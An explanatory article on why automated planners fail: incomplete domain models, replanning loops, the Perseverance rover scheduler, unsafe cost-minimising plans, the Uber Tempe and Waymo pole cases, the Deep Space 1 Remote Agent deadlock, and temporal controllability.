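In one test, two cities each had to ship three heavy containers to the other. Robots loaded the containers onto trucks, but for each manufacturer there was a 70% chance that none of its robots could lift heavy containers. Otherwise, all of them could. A plan that tried robots from k manufacturers therefore succeeded with probability 1 − 0.7ᵏ. The thresholds went up in steps of 0.1.

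| Manufacturers available | Possible models | Best robustness possible | Highest threshold met | Actions in that plan | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 32 | 11 s |
| 2 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 42 | 42 s |
| 3 | 8 | 0.66 | 0.6 | 50 | 108 s |
| 4 | 16 | 0.76 | 0.7 | 58 | 253 s |
| 5 | 32 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 66 | 551 s |

The planner got as far as the thresholds allowed, but every extra manufacturer more than doubled the planning time. It also used unnecessary actions. With five manufacturers available and a threshold of 0.4, it used robots from all five, although two would have given a robustness of 0.51. In a second test, with satellite instruments that might produce spoiled images, the planner ran out of time at a threshold of 0.7 even though a plan with a robustness of 0.7075 existed. It also did poorly when Nguyen and colleagues placed the uncertain conditions at random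 in four standard domains, because there were fewer places where an extra action could help.

These are small problems, and 32 models is not many. Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) later proved in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* that even computing the robustness of a given plan is #P-complete, which roughly means it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. They concluded that the first method suits only small problems. Their newer planner, PISA, uses the robustness measure to guide a partly random search. It handles much larger problems and beat an existing planner for incomplete models on both plan quality and planning time in most of the domains they tried.

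A more basic limit is that the modeller has to suspect the right condition. A modeller who forgot "door open" won't have marked it as possible, so the true model isn't among the 2ᴷ. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) addresses this problem by using examples to build a set of candidate models that can contain facts the modeller never named. In a packing domain, for instance, an unnamed property might apply to the first item, the second, both or neither. The method then looks for the plan most likely to succeed across the candidates. The modeller has to anticipate fewer conditions, but the method needs examples in which the missing fact makes a difference.

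### Does replanning solve the problem?

The warehouse robot can detect the closed door and request a new plan, but this doesn't help because the planner still uses the same wrong model. After the failed move, the robot is still in the corridor with the parcel, the store is empty and the door is closed. The executive sends this state to the planner, which returns the shortest plan from there: move to store, put down. The robot drives up to the closed door again and repeats this until somebody intervenes or its battery runs out.

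Trying again helps when an action fails by chance. If a gripper drops half of all parcels at random, at least one of three attempts will succeed 87.5% of the time. But as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a wrongly modelled action either always fails or always succeeds, so their planner had to fetch robots from other manufacturers instead of having the first robot try again.

The system has to change its model to get out of the loop. Weber and Bryce's *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* presents an agent that learns about its model while carrying out a plan, so that its later plans improve. In the four-model example, suppose the robot clears the store, leaves the door closed and fails to get in. If nothing else went wrong, the robot needs the door to be open, which rules out two of the four models. If the robot had skipped both steps, its failure would show only that at least one of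 them is necessary, and three models would remain.

By then it may be too late for a corrected model to help. The robot that cleared the store can still open the door and finish the job. But if it opened the door without clearing the store, and the barrier then holds it back, it is stuck even with a corrected model, because it can't close the door again to clear the store. Both five-step plans had a robustness of 2/4, but only one leaves a way to recover. When replanning is expected, the planner should also consider what the robot could still do after a failure, which the robustness figure doesn't measure.

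Bresina and colleagues give three further reasons why a spacecraft can't rely on replanning alone. Its computers are slow, because they have to run on little power and withstand radiation. Many actions are risky enough that people on Earth want to approve them first, and a rover typically receives commands only once a day. Some remedies also need preparation, such as a backup system that may have to warm up before the craft can switch to it. During a landing there is no time for that, even if the planner finds a new plan quickly.

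### Uncertain durations on Mars

A planner can instead assume that everything will take longer than expected. Bresina and colleagues show how this can lower the average score, using the example of a rover that can either dig into the soil and take a spectral image worth 100 points or take a photograph worth 10. If the rover starts at 13:45, the cautious plan always earns 10 points, while the ambitious plan earns anywhere from 0 to 100, with an average of 32.

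Another option is to prepare branches in advance, so that the rover switches to the photograph if it is running late. It is hard to decide where to put the branches, because the point where a plan is most likely to fail may come so late that too little time or power is left for anything useful. Computing the best choice at every moment required about 2.7 million states for this small example, and a real day's plan has around a hundred actions.

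NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in February 2021, now adjusts its own timetable during the day. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes the activity durations on earlier NASA rover missions as very conservative. For Perseverance, a program on Earth was to draw up the schedule at first, and a planner on the rover was to take over later. Because that planner could respond when an activity ran short or long, its designers expected the science team to choose less cautious durations and get more done.

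According to presentation slides from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the mission, the rover reschedules when it wakes up, when a plan becomes active, when a timer goes off, when an activity fails or has to be called off, and when an activity ends earlier or later than scheduled by a set margin (JPL, 2025). So if an activity with a two-hour slot finishes after 80 minutes, the rover can bring the next activity forward instead of waiting for the remaining 40 minutes, provided that the other constraints allow it.

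To save computation, the planner doesn't backtrack across activities it has already placed, so it can miss a better schedule. If it has four hours to fill and places a three-hour activity first, it can no longer fit two activities of two hours each. JPL relies on people on the ground to keep the search order in mind on days when it matters. They can also predict the result, because the scheduling tool on Earth uses the same core algorithm as the rover. This partly answers the objection about approval, since operators still send up the input plan and can study beforehand how the rover might rearrange it.

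The operators have published a good deal about the system. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) was the first of six talks, which ran until March 2025 and also covered the flight software, ground tools and rollout. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) write in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that on-the-spot scheduling reduces wasted time and energy. According to a paper covered in Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet...* (2026), the software, delivered in late 2023, has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%, which is the main measured result.

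That is good evidence that rescheduling recovers time that cautious durations would waste. It is weaker evidence about how often plans fail, because a rover can gain 10% from shorter waits while its activities fail as often as before. Wrong durations are also the easiest modelling errors to correct during execution, since the rover can measure how long an activity took. If an activity fails because an engineer left out a precondition, measuring its duration won't identify the missing condition, and postponing the activity will help only if that condition happens to be true by then.

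## Why can a planner choose a plan that reaches its goal and does harm?

An unsafe plan may do harm without any failure that the system can detect, because the harm involves something that the planner's model leaves out. Every action succeeds, the system reaches its goal, and the monitor receives the expected readings. By contrast, when an activity fails on the Perseverance rover, the rover detects the failure and reschedules.

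The warehouse robot behaves this way when the modeller forgets the precondition "store empty" for the move into the store. The robot skips the clearing step and delivers the parcel in five steps without an error, but it may hit somebody on the way in. The log looks the same whether the store was empty or somebody had to jump aside, so even a long run of successful deliveries is weak evidence that the model is safe.

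Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) write in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that side effects that stop a system from finishing its task are relatively easy to identify, while those that let it finish are typically hard to identify at design time. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house.

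### Why search exploits a missing safety rule

Minimising time makes a planner more likely to break a safety rule that is missing from its model. Clearing a store, slowing down and taking a longer route all add time, so the planner leaves them out unless the model requires them.

Let Π be the set of plans that are valid when the model contains the rule, and Π′ the set that are valid when the rule is missing. Deleting a precondition never makes a plan invalid, so Π′ contains every plan in Π and possibly others. The lowest-cost plan in Π′ therefore costs no more than the lowest-cost plan in Π. If it costs less, it can't be in Π, so it breaks the missing rule. In the warehouse, the lowest-cost plan has six steps with the rule and five without it, so the planner breaks the rule on every delivery.

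A planner that looks for the fastest plan is more likely to choose an unsafe one when it has more plans to choose from. In an invented example, a robot has ten routes to a store, each of which takes 100 seconds plus a 20-second safety stop at a blind corner. Each route has an independent 10% chance that the modeller left the stop out of the model. A planner that picked a route at random would have a 10% chance of skipping a stop. A planner that picks the fastest route will skip one if the modeller left out any of the ten, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 20 routes, the probability rises to 88%.

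Saisubramanian and colleagues give the milder example of a driverless car that drives fast through puddles and splashes pedestrians. Driving this way is optimal if the car is minimising travel time and its model doesn't treat splashing as undesirable.

### Planners that don't minimise cost

Many planners accept the first plan they find. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes one that accepts any plan that achieves its goals and meets its constraints. It adds an action only if the goal or another action needs the result. For the warehouse delivery, this planner starts from "parcel at store" and works backwards. Putting the parcel down requires the robot to be at the store, which requires the move, which requires an open door. If the move no longer requires "store empty", nothing requires the clearing step, so the planner leaves it out without comparing any costs.

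Shrinah and Eder call a plan redundant if some of its steps, taken alone, already reach the goal. In the faulty warehouse model, the safe six-step plan is redundant because it contains the five-step plan. A planner that returns only non-redundant plans therefore can't return the safe one either.

Other planners may be safe by luck. For example, a planner might try actions in the order the model lists them and backtrack only when it gets stuck. The warehouse model lists "clear the store of people" before "open the door", so this planner returns the safe plan even without the precondition. If the modeller swaps the two entries, the robot opens the door first and can then no longer clear the store. A planner that chose between the two at random would enter an uncleared store on about half of its deliveries, while the planner that looks for the shortest plan does so on all of them.

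A missing rule also does no harm when the safe plan is the one the planner ranks best or the only one that reaches the goal. Shrinah and Eder give the example of a microwave oven whose model allows someone to start it with the door open. Doing so causes an error and doesn't heat the food, so a planner that has to heat food closes the door first, although no rule requires it.

This protection can disappear when conditions change. Suppose the robot can reach the store in 60 seconds along the corridor or in 90 seconds through a packing hall full of people, and the modeller forgot to forbid the hall. Nobody notices the mistake, because the planner chooses the corridor, which is faster. When a stack of pallets increases the corridor time to 100 seconds, the planner sends the robot through the hall.

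The argument applies to planners that minimise cost and to any other planner that prefers short plans or adds only the steps it needs, provided that the safety step doesn't also help reach the goal. It explains how search works, but it doesn't establish how often modellers forget to require such a step or how often somebody is in the way when the step is left out.

### Where unsafe plans come from

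The missing precondition is one source of unsafe plans. In the warehouse, the same collision could happen for four reasons:

| Source | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Hazard absent from the model | No fact in the model says whether people are in the store |
| Safety condition absent from the goal | The model contains "store empty", but neither the goal nor any action requires it |
| Wrong cost | The planner may enter an uncleared store for a penalty that is too small |
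| Wrong belief about the state | A sensor reports an empty store when somebody is inside |

Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why hazards are missing from models. Hazards are hard to identify in advance, systems are used in places that differ from where engineers tested them, and people's preferences are difficult to encode. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The problem became known only after the company had begun selling the machines in Asia.

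Modellers also leave hazards out deliberately, because a planner runs faster if its model ignores some of an action's possible outcomes. The system then has to stop and replan when one of those outcomes occurs. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) is about cases where stopping to replan is risky. For example, a robot might drop its parcel in a doorway as the door is closing. The paper proposes using a more detailed model in the situations that lead to these risky states and a simpler one elsewhere.

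A planner can do exactly what it was asked to do and still cause damage if its goal doesn't include the safety condition. Weld and Etzioni imagine a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. They also imagine a program told to bring disk use below 90% that deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up.

Their solution is a constraint called dont-disturb, which takes priority over the goal. If the condition in the constraint is true at the start, it must remain true after every action. For the warehouse robot, the condition could be "the robot is not at the store, or the store is empty". This is true while the robot is at the bay, but moving into the store would make it false unless the store is empty. The planner must therefore put the clearing step back before the move. If it can't, it must find another way to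 deliver the parcel or return no plan, so an unsafe plan may become a failure to plan. A second, weaker constraint, restore, only requires the condition to be true again by the end, and the goal takes priority over it.

The constraint does not need a precondition on each action that might violate it, but someone still has to think of the condition. It is also slightly weaker than the safety property in the earlier sections, because it only prohibits new violations. If the robot is already in the store with a person when the job begins, the constraint does not require it to do anything.

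Safety can also enter the model as a cost. Suppose clearing the store takes 45 seconds, and the modeller adds a penalty of 20 seconds for entering without clearing it. The planner goes straight in because the total cost is 25 seconds lower, and it would do the same for any penalty below 45 seconds. Saisubramanian and colleagues propose a method that limits the extra cost the system may incur to avoid side effects. With a limit of 30 seconds, the robot would never clear the store, however large the penalty. They accept that this makes the method unsuitable where safety is critical. It suits harms like the puddles, which are unpleasant but not serious enough to take the cars off the road.

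A planner with a perfect domain model can still produce an unsafe plan if it has a wrong belief about the state, such as one based on a false report that the store is empty. Detecting a person who isn't there only delays the plan by the 45 seconds it takes to clear the store. In April 2026, driverless cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs that they hadn't recognised and into freeway construction zones, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

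### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona (KPBS (2019) gives her name). She was pushing a bicycle across a road at a place with no pedestrian crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's own data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

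| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately static and travelling along the next lane |
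| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer round; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the delay ends, an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

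The car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed a little, but only because it was approaching a junction where it planned to turn right. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

The system took a mapped route as its initial plan. It then predicted where each nearby object would go and changed the plan if a predicted path crossed its own. It based each prediction on the object's classification and earlier positions. But whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded those positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history. The system also did not assume by default that a pedestrian might cross the road away from a crossing. It could predict this from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

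The one-second delay was deliberate. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the system held off for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

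Uber's prediction software resembled a domain model in that it contained explicit assumptions about what road users do, and engineers could find a missing one and add it. After the crash, Uber changed the software to include crossing the road outside a marked crossing as a possible goal for pedestrians, keep an object's history when its classification changed, and remove the delay. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

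However, the Tempe crash is weak evidence that a planner's search will exploit missing rules. The car kept its speed because its software predicted a clear lane, and the report doesn't describe a planner finding a lower-cost plan by skipping a safety step. The crash seems better explained by a hazard missing from the model and a wrong belief about the state. The delay does look like an error in the cost function, with too much weight on false alarms and too little on real ones, but it was chosen by engineers rather than found by a planner.

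The car needed to avoid Herzberg whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something unknown, and its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. A system that kept track of her positions could have noticed that she was moving towards its lane without knowing what she was. There is also a good case for blaming perception, since the system never identified her correctly. The NTSB isn't entirely consistent about why. In one passage it links the failure to the absence of a crossing and a design that didn't consider jaywalkers, and in another it says that identifying objects is difficult for any such system.

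The case for blaming management is stronger and closer to the official finding. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. She was streaming a television show and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Herzberg's possibly drug-affected crossing of the road, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

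Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier and rarely reviewed the video of its operators. It had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off in autonomous mode, because the Volvo and Uber radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between commands from the two systems. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

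Management's role in the failure is hard to separate from the model's, though. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect jaywalking pedestrians. So the people who ran the tests knew about the hazard and relied on the operator to deal with it.

### The Waymo pole recall

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix was pulling over at low speed in an alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. The speed was 8 mph, according to Gizmodo. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a filing with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, states that a collision like this could happen if four conditions held together:

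- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

The "low damage score" suggests that the planner used the wrong penalty for hitting a pole. Driving planners need to distinguish objects that a car can safely touch, such as a plastic bag, from those it can't. If a planner weighs expected damage against other factors and the damage figure for a pole is too low, it may choose a path through the pole over one around it. This is an inference, because Waymo's filing doesn't explain how the planner used the score and lists the cause of the defect as "not reported". But the pole recall fits the central argument better than Tempe does, since the car seems to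 have detected the object and underestimated the harm of hitting it.

Perception is again an obvious thing to blame, because it produced the score. The map was also at fault, because the first condition would not have held if the map had included a hard edge beside the pole. Waymo changed how its software responds to poles and added the missing edges to its maps. By 6 June, all 672 affected vehicles had the updates. That was the company's entire fleet, according to ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*.

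Management is harder to blame for the response, since Waymo's safety committee began overseeing the analysis the day after the crash. But according to the filing, the affected systems date back to March 2022, so cars had been driving with the fault for more than two years. Like the robot with the forgotten rule about the packing hall, they could drive normally until a route combined the conditions needed to trigger the fault.

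## How can a sound plan be carried out wrongly?

Even if a plan would work, the executive can still send the wrong commands, send them at the wrong time, or stop sending them. In the warehouse, the executive carries out "open the door" by sending a command to the door's controller, which acknowledges it within a tenth of a second. The door then takes 3 to 8 seconds to open. If the executive treats a step as finished once the acknowledgement arrives, it sends the move command immediately, and the robot drives into a door that has barely started to open.

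The plan was right, since the door does open and the robot can then go through. But opening the door counts as finished in the domain model only when "door open" is true, whereas in the executive it counts as finished when the controller has received the command.

### What an executive does

The steps of a plan are usually too coarse to send to a machine. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues describe in *Remote Agent Experiment* how the executive on Deep Space 1 broke each step into single commands as it ran. For the step "take navigation images", it commanded the camera to take a series of pictures and checked throughout that the camera stayed on. It ran several such tasks in parallel and could start a command in response to an event rather than at a fixed time.

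The executive had to wait for confirmation before sending some commands. To start the ion engine from standby, it turned on the power, set the thrust level and waited for confirmation of that level before telling the attitude control software to change mode. The warehouse executive doesn't wait for confirmation that the door is open before it moves.

Parallel tasks can also interfere with each other. If one task needs the camera on, another must not turn it off, so each task on Deep Space 1 first locked the conditions it relied on. When a locked condition failed, the executive interrupted the tasks that needed it and tried to restore it, either by repeating a command or by requesting a repair from a diagnosis program called Livingstone. The executive requested a new plan only if no repair worked in time.

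A repair that is right for one task can disrupt another. The mechanisms that pointed the engine and the solar panels shared a circuit board, and one way to fix a communication fault in either was to turn the board off and on again. Doing this to fix the engine's mechanism temporarily cut off control of the panels.

### The Remote Agent in flight

The Remote Agent team had planned a 12-hour trial followed by a six-day one. In March 1999 the project asked for less engine thrust and told them not to turn the camera off, so the team compressed the longer trial into two days. Then an unrelated fault on the spacecraft used up a week of the schedule, and the project agreed to skip the 12-hour trial.

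The two-day trial began on Monday 17 May at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time. The planner's search for its first plan was longer than it had been on the ground, which worried the team until they found that the spacecraft had a different file of target asteroids from the one used on the ground. The Remote Agent then dealt with a simulated fault in the camera switch, made a new plan, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine.

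At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not turned the engine off when it should have. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although it still responded to direct commands and the spacecraft was in no apparent danger. The team used those commands to collect information, then ended the trial. They had met about 70% of their objectives, according to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*.

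By late afternoon the team had found the fault, and they soon wrote a patch. Overnight, in about ten hours, they also wrote and tested a six-hour trial to cover the remaining 30%. The project accepted the new trial but refused the patch because it needed more testing. It also judged that the fault was very unlikely to recur within six hours. That estimate was weaker than it sounds, because it came from experience on the ground, where the fault had never appeared. The team also prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives if the fault came back.

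The earlier fault didn't recur on Friday 21 May, but a different one appeared. As the ion engine was starting, a message about its state was lost between the flight software and the Remote Agent. The executive never received confirmation and stopped the start-up sequence, as it was designed to do. From then on, the Remote Agent held incorrect information about the engine. The mismatch was harmless and the trial met its remaining objectives, but Bernard and colleagues report that nobody determined why the message was lost.

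They add that repeating the sensor values regularly would have avoided the problem. The warehouse robot has the same weakness if its door sensor reports only changes. If the "door open" message is lost, the robot waits indefinitely in front of an open door. If the sensor repeated its reading every second, losing one message would delay the robot by only a second.

The Remote Agent met 100% of its objectives but had an execution fault in each of its two trials. The objectives were to demonstrate abilities, such as making a plan on board and replanning after a failure, so meeting them is little evidence of reliability.

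### How two tasks came to wait for each other

The first fault was a deadlock, in which two parts of a program each wait for the other. Two tasks in the executive took turns, each waking the other by signalling an event. A counter recorded how many events had arrived, so that a task wouldn't go to sleep if a new event had come in while it was busy. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, show the code, which in plain words looks like this:

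```
repeat forever:
    if no new event has arrived since the last count:
        sleep until the next event
    save the current count
    signal the other task
```

The fault lies between the second line and the third:

1. The first task checks the counter, finds no new event and decides to sleep.
2. Before it falls asleep, the second task signals an event.
3. The first task goes to sleep anyway, because it has already done its check.
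4. The second task waits for a signal that only the first task can send.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which task acts first. The usual remedy is to put the check and the sleep into a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks can't interrupt. The event then arrives either before the check, in which case the first task stays awake, or after the task has fallen asleep, in which case the event wakes it.

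Testing is a poor way to find such faults. The race had come out right thousands of times on the ground, and the fault hadn't appeared in more than 300 hours of system tests on the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's flight testbed. But a race that goes wrong once in 10,000 times has a 74% chance of coming out right 3,000 times in a row. The odds also depend on the operating system and what else is running, so a race that is nearly always safe on the ground may be less safe in flight. Pecheur (2000), in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, goes further and concludes that a successful test of a concurrent program doesn't guarantee success even in the scenario tested, since the same inputs can lead to a different order of events next time.

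### What the model checker had found two years earlier

In April and May 1997, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had examined another part of the same executive with Spin, a model checker that tries every order in which parallel tasks can run. They rewrote about 3,000 lines of the program as a 500-line model, leaving out most details that didn't concern the locks. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks and the verification about one week. Each Spin run explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds.

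They checked whether every task releases its locks before it ends, and whether the executive stops every task that relies on a locked condition if that condition fails. Spin produced one counterexample to the first property and three to the second, and they also found a harmless inefficiency. According to the group, the programmers thought testing would probably not have found these errors.

One of the errors had the same structure as the deadlock that later occurred in flight. A background task compared the locks with the state of the spacecraft and slept when nothing had changed. If a condition failed after the check but before the sleep, the task did not detect the failure, and other tasks carried on as if the condition still held. The group suggested a critical section, which would also have prevented the later deadlock.

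Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why nobody caught the second instance. The 1997 work was meant to evaluate the verification method, not to approve the Remote Agent, and the group had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole executive. The programmers also wrote the faulty code after that work ended. The team's own tests helped little because they mainly targeted the domain models and exercised the executive's general-purpose code only as a side effect.

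After the flight, the Ames group tested whether model checking could have found the fault quickly. They received the source code on a Friday without being told where the error was. Some of them picked out about 700 suspicious lines and passed them to colleagues, who built a small model in Java. By Sunday morning, the model checker had found the deadlock.

That was fast, but finding the fault before launch would have been harder. The group already knew that something had gone wrong in the communication between a planner process and an executive process, and members of both halves of the group recognised the pattern from 1997. They also simplified the model by hand. The real program's event counter could grow without limit, so they reset theirs after every third event to limit the number of states, but they didn't prove that this preserved every error. The experiment is good evidence that a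 model checker can confirm a suspected fault within days, though the 1997 work is better evidence that it can find such faults when nobody suspects them.

### When nobody knows how long a step will take

An executive without bugs can still send a command at the wrong time if the plan specifies a fixed time and the world varies. Suppose the warehouse robot waits right in front of a door that takes 3 to 8 seconds to open, then drives into the store. If every duration in that range is equally likely, starting the move at second 5 fails 60% of the time because the door isn't open yet. Starting at second 8 is always late enough but wastes 2.5 seconds on average. Starting when the sensor detects that the door is open wastes no time.

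Whether each rule works also depends on the deadline and on whether the door stays open. In the last column below, the door begins to close 2 seconds after it has opened unless the robot is already in the doorway.

| When the move starts | Robot must be inside by second 12 | Robot must be inside by second 10 | By second 12, and the door closes again |
|---|---|---|---|
| At second 5 | fails if opening takes over 5 s | fails if opening takes over 5 s | fails if opening takes over 5 s |
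| At second 8 | always works | always fails | fails if opening takes under 6 s |
| When the sensor reports "open" | always works | fails if opening takes over 6 s | always works |

A plan is strongly controllable if one fixed timetable works for every duration in the range. The plan in the first column is strongly controllable, because starting at second 8 always works. The plan in the last column isn't, because the robot must start at second 8 or later if the door is slow, but by second 5 if it is fast.

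That plan is still dynamically controllable, meaning the executive has a strategy that works for every duration and uses only what it has observed so far. If two futures look the same up to a decision, the strategy has to make the same decision in both, so it can't depend on what happens later. If the robot had to set off exactly one second before the door finished opening, a suitable start time would exist for every duration, but the executive couldn't determine it in time.

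The plan in the middle column isn't controllable in either sense. With a slow door, the robot can't start before second 8 and so can't be inside before second 12. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) proves more generally that if the deadline for a job made up of several tasks doesn't allow for every task taking its longest time, neither a fixed schedule nor a strategy that reacts to events can guarantee meeting it. The modeller then has to relax the deadline, speed up the door or accept that the robot will sometimes be late.

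### Checking a flexible plan as a game

Timeline planners often return flexible plans, which give a range of times for each event instead of an exact time. A flexible plan is not necessarily controllable, because the executive can set some of the exact times but others depend on the world. *Analyzing Flexible Timeline-based Plans*, by Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, checks such plans by treating execution as a game between the executive and the world. In the warehouse, the executive chooses when to start the move, and the world determines when the door finishes opening, at any moment from second 3 to second 8. The executive wins if it completes the plan without breaking a constraint.

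They express the game in timed game automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached. Some transitions belong to the executive and the others to the world. The translation uses three kinds of automaton:

- One for each changing part of the system, such as the door, with the permitted durations of each of its states.
- One for each timeline in the plan, with the range of times for each event.
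- An observer, which moves to an error state and stays there if the system departs from the plan or breaks a constraint between timelines.

A program called UPPAAL-TIGA then searches for a strategy that keeps the observer out of its error state until every timeline has ended. If it finds one, the plan is dynamically controllable. Otherwise, it returns a counter-strategy, which shows how events outside the executive's control can make the plan fail. With the 10-second deadline, the plan fails if the door takes more than 6 seconds to open.

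Cesta and colleagues tested this check on 3- to 10-day plans for a spacecraft orbiting a planet. The spacecraft carried up to two instruments, which had to warm up, take measurements and turn off. Each of these activities lasted about two minutes, and its end time could vary by up to 10 seconds. With one instrument, every check took less than half a second. With two instruments, a 10-day plan and the full 10 seconds of variation, a check took 7.2 seconds when the executive controlled the end times of all activities and 8.2 seconds when it controlled none of them.

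So checking a plan for controllability can take little computation, at least when the uncertainty is small. A variation of 10 seconds in two minutes is small compared with that of a door that can take more than twice as long on one day as on another. Also, only one instrument could run at a time. The result also fails if the warehouse door sometimes takes 9 seconds in cold weather.

A winning strategy is useful only if the executive follows it. An executive that moves as soon as the controller acknowledges will hit the door even if the check succeeded. Some methods link the check more closely to execution. According to *Proactive and Reactive Constraint Programming for Stochastic Project Scheduling with Maximal Time-Lags* (2024), some dynamic controllability algorithms add waits to the network of timing constraints, and another algorithm then uses that network to choose start times during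 execution.

### Is this a planning failure at all?

Incorrect execution is arguably ordinary software failure. The deadlock on Deep Space 1 could have happened in any program with parallel tasks, and fixing it required no knowledge of spacecraft or planning.

The robot that moves too early is different because its fault appears only when somebody compares the executive with the domain model. The executive may look correct on its own, because it sends each command in order and receives each acknowledgement. The domain model also looks correct on its own, because opening the door makes "door open" true, as it does in the warehouse. If a project assigns execution and planning to different teams, it may not have anyone responsible for comparing the two.

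The Remote Agent project was organised much like this. Its planner, executive and diagnosis program each had its own models of the spacecraft, written by a separate team. To learn how the Remote Agent controlled the camera, one had to ask three people. Bernard and colleagues suggested that future projects give each team a part of the spacecraft instead, so that the same people would write all three models of the camera. They also reported work on a unified modelling language.

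Separate models do have an advantage. When the team learned late in the project how the flight software behaved, they had to change the executive's models, but these changes typically didn't spread to the planner's. With a single model detailed enough for both programs, every such change would have affected the planner, which would also have had more to search through. For the warehouse, it would take less work than building a single model to keep both and make the executive check the sensor for "door open" before it treats the step as finished. The executive would then use the planner's definition of "finished", although it would still depend on the sensor being right.

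## How often do planning faults reach the real world, and how serious are they?

Shrinah and Eder warn that unsafe plans could have catastrophic consequences. Testing that warning requires knowing how much harm planning faults have caused and how far the systems travelled in that time. In the public record, bug studies and recall filings sort failures by cause but omit mileage, and the crash statistics that include mileage don't separate planning faults from other causes.

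### Bugs in open-source driving software

In 2020, Garcia and colleagues studied two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), they collected 499 bugs from the projects' code changes and classified them by hand into 13 root causes, 20 symptoms and 18 components. The components included planning, and the symptoms included faults in speed and trajectory.

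The same survey gives the share of planning and control bugs in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. Tang and colleagues collected 235 bugs from its code repository and its users' discussions, and 61 of them (25.95%) were in planning and control. Only the interface with different car models had more, with 74 bugs (31.48%).

Planning faults may not account for a quarter of the danger just because they account for a quarter of the bugs. A developer may fix a planning bug before any car runs the code, and a bug that causes a jerky lane change counts the same as one that makes the car overlook a pedestrian. The OpenPilot category also combines planning with control, so it doesn't distinguish bad plans from good plans that the car carried out badly. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) later examined how developers fix bugs in Apollo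 and Autoware, but none of these counts shows how often a fault reached the road.

### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

A company that finds a safety defect in its cars reports it to the regulator, NHTSA. Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, own their cars and usually repair them by updating the software, often before they announce the recall. In nine of their recalls from 2025 and 2026, the car's driving decisions were at least part of the problem.

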